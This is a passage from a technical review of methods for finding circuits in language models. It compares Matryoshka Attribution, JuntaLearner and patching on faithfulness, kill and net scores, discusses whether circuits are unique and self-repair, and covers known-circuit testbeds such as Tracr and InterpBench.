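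Training across all circuit sizes also helps. Two older kinds of learned mask, each trained at one size, trailed Matryoshka Attribution by averages of 0.44 and 0.59 in CPR on the public test set. The gap shrank to 0.21 when Arora and colleagues trained those masks separately at many sizes and used the best one for each point on the curve, but this took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka Attribution.

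The edge-level version of Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6, while the runner-up on the leaderboard averaged 1.95. Matryoshka Attribution was ahead on every pair, by 46% to 343%. The validation results include Edge Pruning, which also trains on the task. Matryoshka Attribution averaged 6.59 there, compared with 2.53 for Edge Pruning and 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs, so training on the task doesn't by itself explain the lead.

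### JuntaLearner: training on removal

JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, instead ablates a proposed set of components and leaves the rest of the model alone. It searches for the sets whose removal does the most damage.

The motivation is that backup heads can hide the effect of patching other heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched GPT-2's name movers as a group, the logit difference fell by only 0.14 because backup heads took over. Patching the backups reduced it by 0.74, so a ranking based on these effects would put the backups first. They then repeated the measurement while holding random sets of later components at their original values, so that those components could not compensate. The effect of the name movers rose to 1.16, and that of the backups fell to 0.60. They call the fixed components *witnesses*, a term from the philosophy of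 causation.

JuntaLearner gives every component a trainable score and adds random noise to the scores to draw sets of a chosen size. It ablates each set and raises the scores of the components in it if the ablation is damaging. Training starts with large sets, which can reveal effects that appear only when several components are ablated together, and moves to smaller ones, which help distinguish between the components in a set. The method then ranks each component by how strongly training pushed its score in total, with a limit on the influence of any single step.

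The large sets mattered more than the witnesses. Training with shrinking sets gave better results than training on single components on all three models tested. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed made every score worse on GPT-2 small and Llama, and the default settings for all three models use no witnesses. A set that contains both a head and its backup already exposes their joint effect, which may be why witnesses add so little.

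In the researchers' own comparison of fifteen model-task combinations, JuntaLearner with default settings was about as good as exact patching of single heads. Both averaged 0.59 on the circuit recognition score for faithfulness. On the same score for *kill*, the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit is removed, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 and exact patching 0.64. A tuned version of JuntaLearner did slightly better, but the researchers chose its settings for each combination using the same score they reported, which favours the tuned version. JuntaLearner's benefit is mainly speed on large models. On Llama's slowest task, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97 minutes. It was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

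On MIB, JuntaLearner's summed 1 − CMD was 9.1, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, whose lead in CPR came mostly from overshoot. The comparison used the public test set and a single training run per pair. It covered only node-level circuits, not the edge-level circuits that had a CPR of 5.6. Those circuits must overshoot too, because a CPR of 5.6 means their faithfulness is at least 4.6 away from 1 on average.

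### What a rising score shows

Arora and colleagues openly state what they trained on. They argue that interpretability researchers should define what they want from an explanation as an objective and use gradient descent to find the explanation. This is reasonable if the objective matches what the researcher wants. For example, someone looking for the components that most strengthen an answer can use a high CPR directly, and the overshoot is not a defect for that purpose.

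A method that scores every edge could in principle overfit the peculiarities of its training prompts, but then its lead should disappear on new ones. The lead held on the private test set, even though the indirect object prompts there use new names and objects. The method's ranking of edges therefore reflects something stable about how the model responds to these tasks.

Held-out prompts can't show whether the measure rewards the right thing, because they use the same kind of counterfactual, ablation and score as the training prompts. Arora and colleagues provide evidence on whether it does. They trained node-level Matryoshka Attribution with different objectives on ten tasks, two from MIB and eight from other studies, and compared the results on CPR and on compactness, their measure of how early in a ranking the circuit gives the right answer.

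| Training objective | Average CPR | Average compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Increase the probability of the right answer | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Match the full model's output (KL divergence) | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Match the full model's faithfulness (CMD) | 0.96 | 0.52 |

CPR varies by 0.7 across the rows, even though the method, model and training data are the same. That is more than the gap between EAP and EAP-IG in the 2025 baselines. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so a CPR near 1 is not a failure for the last two objectives. A method can therefore rank higher on a CPR leaderboard because it uses a different objective, as well as because it searches better. Integrated gradients had a compactness of 0.50 on the same ten tasks, so training improved compactness very little.

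For edges, the standard version of Matryoshka Attribution has an average compactness of 0.83 on the validation data, lower than the 0.93 of the method it overtook, EAP-IG with blended inputs. A version that draws small sizes more often during training reaches about 0.92 and still has a CPR of 6.29. The method can therefore find small circuits that give the right answer, but entrants competing on CPR have little reason to choose that version.

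The second defence is that node rankings transfer between tasks. Arora and colleagues learned rankings on one Llama task and tested them on others. Rankings carried over well between related tasks, such as MIB's subtraction task and another study's addition and month-calculation tasks. These rankings agreed on two attention heads that earlier work on arithmetic had also identified. Transfer was better between tasks whose scores correlated more strongly, as expected if the scores reflect shared mechanisms.

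This is better evidence than a high score on the training task, because the training did not reward success on the second task. The same result could also arise if the ranking favoured general-purpose components that many tasks need. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested for this by removing each circuit and subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to its own. On the circuit recognition score, which measures this difference, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.36, JuntaLearner 0.48 and exact patching of single heads 0.47. Some of the components that Matryoshka Attribution ranks highly are therefore probably less specific to the task. But JuntaLearner also has an advantage here, because each method does best on the test that resembles its training, and JuntaLearner trains by removing circuits while Matryoshka Attribution trains by keeping them.

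Earlier findings about particular components offer a check that neither method trained on. In GPT-2 small, Matryoshka Attribution gives a high score to head 6 of layer 9, one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues identified. Integrated gradients and exact patching both rank it near the bottom. Single patches should miss this kind of head when backups are present, so training with many components ablated seems to have found a real effect.

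The results for individual neurons give less reason to trust CPR. Another research group had used interventions to identify important neurons in one layer of Llama for four tasks: addition and calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Arora and colleagues checked how highly each method ranked these neurons. The two older learned-mask methods found them no more often than chance, yet their average CPRs on the four tasks were 2.8 and 3.5. Integrated gradients ranked the neurons much higher but had an average CPR of only 1.1. Matryoshka Attribution did well on both measures with one optimizer setting, but with the default setting it also found the neurons only at chance level. The list of neurons covers one layer and is surely incomplete, but the results show that a mask can strengthen the right answer well beyond the full model's level without prioritizing neurons that the model is known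 to use.

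## What a faithful circuit leaves undetermined

Researchers usually want to claim that a faithful circuit is the mechanism behind the behaviour, which is a stronger claim than that it is sufficient. The stronger claim can be false even when the circuit is perfectly faithful. Other circuits may be just as faithful, and the model may not need this one or may use it for nearly everything. The circuit may also give right answers where the model gives wrong ones.

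### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

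Choosing one of the 85 circuits doesn't settle what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues labelled each neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations, and usually several gates fit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and AND if it is between 1 and 2. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent labellings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

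These counts overstate the disagreement, because a working circuit with one harmless extra edge counts as a second circuit. Keeping only the smallest circuits would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that more than one explanation still remained. Their networks are also very unlike language models. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so a model trained on many tasks might have fewer alternatives per task. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, since any working circuit will do.

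GPT-2 small has alternative circuits too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find a circuit for the indirect object task, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. Both circuits scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, compared with about 46 for two random sets of those sizes. Further searches produced 20 good circuits with less and less in common, as well as a circuit of three edges. None of those three edges was essential, because the search still found good circuits after the researchers removed any one of them.

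Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task and normally uses all of them, but their own results leave room for doubt. They replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, so the remaining components ran on inputs they would never receive in the intact model. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, although the rest included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the second one works only when everything outside it is replaced with zeros. In both cases, the model lacks two independent routes to the answer. The search can solve the task with three edges out of 32,491, so it may be finding ways to do the task that the model doesn't use.

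### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can also have different edges and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model sees a random series of words, later sees the start of that series again, and must produce the word that came next. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

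In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared an average of 37% of the edges found in either circuit. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the difference between circuits from different bands was noise in the search. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining edges mattered by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those that ACDC had found in only one. If these extra edges were specific to rare words, they should help with rare words and do little elsewhere. But their average benefit in the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the benefit in their own. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest.

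The researchers also took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

Such results mean little unless the same tests can detect two mechanisms where two exist. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue word told the model to copy from the prompt, and another told it to answer from a memorized table. In the six models that demonstrably used different components for the two rules, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

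This answers part of the worry about uniqueness. Rare and common words probably never needed separate copying mechanisms, and an overlap of 37% is far above the 4% overlap between Chen and colleagues' two circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they can't rule out that a model has several independent routes. But when they ablated a single circuit, accuracy fell to exactly zero for 69 of the 75, which is hard to explain if a second complete route was still intact.

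The number of alternatives may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative sufficient groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

A single search is a poor basis for saying which edges matter. Of the edges that ACDC found in only one condition, about nine in ten appeared in just one of three runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs, keeping the edges that most of them select, and testing exactly those edges. In the largest model, keeping every outgoing edge of the shared core's nodes raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points, which would have hidden how incomplete the core was.

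### Self-repair

Whether a circuit is necessary is a separate question from whether it is unique. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the difficulty with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so removing her throw doesn't change the outcome, even though her rock caused it.

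In GPT-2 small, the name movers correspond to Suzy and the backup name movers to Billy. The backups stay largely inactive until someone ablates the name movers, and then they take over. Researchers call this *self-repair* or the Hydra effect.

Self-repair also complicates faithfulness. If a circuit contains the backup heads but not the name movers, a faithfulness test ablates the name movers, which causes the backups to take over. The circuit could then score well even though its heads do little in the intact model.

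### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to test more than faithfulness. They turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
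- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

A circuit passes if the test finds no significant violation.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" characters | Compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
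| Reversing a sequence | Compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the circuits that programmers had built into the model passed every test, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. The failures on the equivalence test are the least worrying, because the result depends on how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not on the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes.

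The other failures are more informative. After Shi and colleagues ablated the indirect object circuit, the rest of GPT-2 small still carried some task-relevant information. They could also remove about 20% of that circuit's edges, and about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because they didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

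The published circuits did much better against random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, probably because even a random circuit that large usually lacks an important edge. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random circuits of equal size drawn from the rest of the model. With counterfactual replacement values, ablating either the indirect object circuit or the greater-than circuit alone distorted the output more than ablating the whole model.

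### Kill and net

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' kill score, the share of the behaviour that removing a circuit destroys, puts necessity on the same scale as faithfulness:

kill = (m(N) − m(N∖C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N∖C) is the average logit difference with only the circuit ablated, and the other terms are the same as for faithfulness. In the invented model, the logit difference goes from +4 to −2 when everything is ablated. If ablating a circuit lowers it to +2.5, the circuit's kill is (4 − 2.5) / 6 = 0.25. Kill equals 1 minus the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, so it measures the same thing as the test that Marks and colleagues applied to a circuit's complement. A circuit with high faithfulness and low kill is sufficient but dispensable, as the name movers are when their backups remain.

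A high kill can still come from destroying something that every task needs. The *net* score therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

Suppose a circuit has a kill of 0.8 on its own task and 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 on three others. The negative value counts as 0, so that an improvement on one task can't cancel damage to another. The average damage is then 0.27, and net is 0.8 − 0.27 = 0.53. The cap at 1 keeps a circuit from scoring higher by distorting the output more than full ablation does, which the two GPT-2 circuits did in Shi and colleagues' tests.

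Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in each of three models, using circuits of attention heads only. The table gives average circuit recognition scores, which favour rankings that do well with few heads. The patching and gradient methods here rank heads by signed effect.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net on any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
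| Exact patching | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

JuntaLearner and exact patching have the best average faithfulness, kill and net scores, but the ranking of the methods below them depends on the metric. On average, Matryoshka Attribution is well ahead of EAP on faithfulness, about level on kill and well behind on net. It beats JuntaLearner on faithfulness for eight of the fifteen model-task pairs, but loses to it on kill for twelve and on net for thirteen.

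Net can reveal a problem that kill misses, as EAP-IG's results on Qwen3-1.7B show. Its kill matched that of the strongest methods on four of the five tasks, but its net was negative on three, so removing those circuits damaged other tasks more than the intended one. The heads it ranked highest were often the same from task to task.

A correct circuit can have a low net score. Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit includes *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what followed it. Induction is also one of the five tasks in this comparison, so removing a correct indirect object circuit should damage induction and lower the net score. Net is best read as a measure of how selectively someone could switch the behaviour off, which depends on the model as well as the method.

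Circuits that include MLP blocks can be even less specific to their task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared removing a task's own circuit with removing the circuits for five other tasks, in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the others did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

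The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks also overlapped more (0.56) than the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task (0.23). In Llama-3.2-3B, the components shared across tasks were mostly MLP blocks. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks may need the same block for different reasons. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied so much between prompts that the neurons recurring in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

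### Errors the circuit doesn't make

If a circuit explains how a model chooses between two names, it should also choose the wrong name when the model does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 indirect object prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. Because fewer than 1% of the prompts barely affect an overall average, the researchers measured how often the circuit's answer matched the model's separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

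| Circuit | Replacement values | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | Counterfactual | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Average | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Counterfactual | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
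| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Average | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Counterfactual | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Average | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Counterfactual | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

A coin toss between the two possible answers would reproduce half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits reproduce far fewer because they give the right name instead. With counterfactual values, the Edge Pruning circuits have an almost perfect average faithfulness of 1.002 but reproduce fewer than a fifth of the errors. All three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, rather than ones that give the right answer.

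Circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers less reliably than its right ones, and this can't be only because errors are rare and so have little effect on the search. On the hard ARC science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the prompts used in the search, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 54% of the model's wrong answers and 80% of its right ones. In a test on the indirect object task, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search. Agreement on errors rose from 9% to 37%, but agreement on right answers fell from 99% to 91%.

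A better objection is that the model prefers many of its wrong answers by only a small margin, so almost any change to its logits will flip the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. Margin size accounted for the whole gap for Llama on the hard ARC questions with 2% of the edges, where the circuit reproduced 47% of the narrow right answers and 55% of the errors. But a gap of 15 to 21 points remained for Gemma on the easy ARC questions at several circuit sizes, and a gap remained for every indirect object circuit in the table.

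Zhang and colleagues showed what the 26-head circuit was missing. They searched for attention heads to add back at particular word positions and settled on 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the full model got wrong, the larger circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, until it lost as many right answers as the larger circuit, reproduced 20%.

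Many of the recovered errors depended on which object was being given. For the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced, the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object word, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. In most of these, the object affected the choice of name through the heads in the published circuit that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had therefore found heads that help produce both the errors and the right answers, but had left out some of the information those heads receive.

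Whether a test reveals such a gap again depends on the replacement values. Averages over many prompts blur the object word, so the circuit's own heads must carry that information. When the values come from the Sally prompt, which keeps the apple, every ablated edge still carries information about it. A circuit tested that way could reproduce an error caused by the object without containing the heads that read it.

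## Testbeds whose circuits are known

Researchers must already know a model's circuit to check directly whether a localization method has found it. A *known-circuit testbed* is a set of models that researchers build or train to contain circuits they have specified in advance. Researchers can be more certain of the circuit in a model they build, but a trained model is more natural.

### Compiling a program into weights

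*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One kind changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. Another selects which positions to read from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

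Their main example is the program behind the model that Miller and colleagues tested, which outputs the share of "x" characters so far. It has two steps:

1. Mark each position with 1 if its character is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point.

For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the first step into an MLP block and the second into an attention head. It also gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. This model's residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the outputs.

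We know a compiled model's circuit with certainty because the compiler put it there, but the model looks very different from a trained one. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of its weights and activations are zero. It also never stores several variables in overlapping dimensions, which trained models seem to do. A method could do well on such a model just by ruling out the many parts that output nothing.

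Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more natural by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed model for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer closely matched the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The original stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model stored it as a quantity along a single dimension, so the program no longer described the model exactly. Training that makes the weights more natural can also change the algorithm unless it is designed to prevent this.

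### Training a network to follow a program

*Interchange intervention training* (IIT) provides such a constraint. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, developed it to give networks a useful internal structure, and others later used it to build testbeds. The researcher assigns each variable of a program to a part of the network. Training then patches both in the same way. It runs each of them on a base input b, with one variable or its assigned part set to the value it has on a source input s. The program's output is the target for the network:

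L(IIT) = Σ Loss( P(b, V←s), N(b, Π(V)←s) )

P is the program, N is the network, V is a variable in the program and Π(V) is the part of the network assigned to it. The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and Loss measures how far apart the two outputs are. If the loss is zero for every pair, patching Π(V) always has the same effect as changing V.

A network can give the right answer on every input and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that computes whether two inputs are both true (1) or not. It has two neurons:

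h₁ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂

h₂ = 0.05·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. In the program, one variable stores the first input and the other stores the second. If we run the base input (1, 0) and patch the second variable from the source input (0, 1), both of the program's variables are true, so it answers "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.45 and the patched h₂ is 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so it answers "false". The network had relied on each neuron receiving a little information about the other input.

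Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, here the share of swaps on which network and program agree, is 81%. A single training update on one failed swap raised it to 100%.

### Why parts outside the circuit need a penalty

IIT patches only the parts of the network that correspond to a variable, so the other parts can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network sums its nodes' outputs, and node A outputs 3x + 2, node B outputs x and node C outputs −x. A is the circuit. The table shows what happens on the input x = 1.

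| Run | A | B | C | Network's output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A patched from x = 4 | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B patched from x = 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

The network passes the first two tests, which are the only ones IIT uses. But B and C both affect the output, so A alone does not carry out the computation. A localization method that included B and C would score lower for reporting a real effect.

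*Strict* interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues introduced, adds the third test. It patches a part W that lies outside the circuit and penalizes any change from the correct answer y(b):

L(strict) = Σ Loss( y(b), N(b, W←s) )

A third loss measures ordinary accuracy, without patching. In the example, B and C can satisfy the strictness loss only if their outputs stop depending on x, but they can still contribute constants. If B always outputs 7 and C always outputs −7, patching either from another input changes nothing.

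In networks trained with IIT alone, patching some parts outside the circuit often changed the output. In networks trained with SIIT, which adds the extra loss, it rarely or never did. The first version of SIIT patched only one outside part at a time, so it could miss two parts that each compensate when the other is patched. For later models, Gupta and colleagues patched a random half of the outside parts together to discourage this kind of compensation.

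### InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained with SIIT. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a program that Tracr can compile. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an earlier collection. Each model does only one task, such as removing consecutive duplicates from a sequence, flagging spam by its keywords or checking whether a word has an odd or even number of letters.

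Tracr's models usually have one or two heads per layer, so the researchers gave the new models up to four. They assigned each head in the Tracr model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, which left some heads outside the circuit. They trained the 16 models used in their main comparison until every swap they checked, inside and outside the circuit, gave the right result on held-out inputs.

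The remaining model performs indirect object identification and has six layers of four heads each. Its circuit is a simplified version of the one that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small, with one part for each of the three stages. The researchers assigned each part to an entire layer, so the answer key lists the layers in the circuit but doesn't distinguish between the heads within them.

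The fifth model in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark comes from the InterpBench collection. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the same collection to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do.

### Scoring a ranking by AUROC

When the circuit is known, researchers can score a method's ranking of edges against it directly. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

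Take a model with four edges, two of which belong to the circuit:

| Edge | Method's score | In the true circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | No |
| 3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.1 | No |

Pairing each true edge (1 and 3) with each of the other edges (2 and 4) gives four pairs. Edge 1 ranks above both edge 2 and edge 4. Edge 3 ranks above edge 4 but below edge 2. The method orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

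The curve gives the same result. Lower the cut-off one edge at a time, and plot the share of true edges kept against the share of other edges kept:

| Edges kept | Share of true edges kept | Share of other edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 0.5 over the first half of its width and 1 over the second half, so the area is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. A method such as ACDC returns a circuit instead of a ranking, so Gupta and colleagues ran it at many thresholds to trace the curve.

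AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of circuit size, but when true edges are rare it can be high even for a method whose top-ranked edges are wrong. Suppose a model has 2 true edges and 100 others, and a method ranks 5 of the others above both true edges and the remaining 95 below them. Its AUROC is 0.95, but its two highest-ranked edges are both wrong.

### Which methods find the circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models. Two of them were versions of subnetwork probing (SP), an early learned-mask method, one with a mask value for each node and the other with a mask value for each edge. ACDC did best overall, and the table compares it with the others. The middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen one from the other method, counting ties as half.

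| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Node-level SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The clear lead over node-level SP is new. When Conmy and colleagues compared the two methods, mostly on circuits that human analysts had published, the methods performed about equally well. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts every edge between two selected nodes as selected. This probably gives node-level SP some edges that it had no way to reject.

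The 16 models tested were too few to separate EAP-IG from ACDC, so the evidence doesn't establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. ACDC's lead over edge-level SP was statistically significant, and its lead over EAP-IG was slightly larger, but both leads were small. The three methods are best treated as close in performance, with plain EAP far behind. ACDC also did worse than every method except EAP on the odd-or-even task, and the researchers leave the reason open.

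They suggest that EAP and SP performed poorly because gradients in these models are very small, possibly because training continued until the models were perfect on every swap. ACDC doesn't use gradients, and EAP-IG may avoid the problem because it averages gradients over several blended inputs.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If all gradients shrank by the same factor, EAP's scores would shrink together and its ranking would stay the same, so the gradients would have to have shrunk unevenly for the explanation to hold. Edge-level SP also relies on gradients, yet it did nearly as well as ACDC. If the explanation is right, EAP's poor result comes partly from how researchers trained the testbed. Ordinary training doesn't make a language model perfect at each task, so EAP might do better on models trained that way.

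In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same 16 models to study what kinds of mistakes localization methods make. They compared EAP and EAP-IG with their own method, CircuitLasso, which uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. CircuitLasso doesn't use patching.

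| Method | Missed edges per model | Spurious edges per model | Missed edges as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% |

These circuits have only two to eight edges, or 3.3 on average, so EAP-IG missed about half of the edges. A looser cut-off would reduce the misses but add spurious edges, so the figures describe the methods at the circuit sizes Yin and colleagues used and don't show that the methods are generally too cautious. In all nine models with two true edges, EAP-IG found exactly one and added no spurious edges. This strangely regular result could be due to the test set-up or the answer key as well as the method.

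CircuitLasso made exactly as many errors as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 models and took about a third of the time. Strict training may have helped CircuitLasso, which relies on correlations. According to Gupta and colleagues, strict training makes parts outside the circuit constant across the task's inputs, and a constant can't predict anything in a regression. In a pretrained model, by contrast, many components vary together without affecting one another.

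### How realistic the models are

To judge how realistic the compiled and SIIT networks were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with "natural" networks, which they trained on the same tasks without specifying a circuit. For the task of computing the share of "x" characters, they plotted the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix from each kind of network. The KL divergence from the natural network's distribution was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT network.

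They also checked whether a localization method behaves similarly on natural, SIIT and compiled networks. They ran ACDC at several thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with averages, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for natural networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for SIIT networks and 0.57 with those for compiled ones. Circuits in SIIT networks also tended to be harder for ACDC to recover than those in compiled networks.

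Networks trained with IIT alone were slightly closer to natural ones on both measures than SIIT networks were, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. The strictness loss may make networks slightly less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support that claim.

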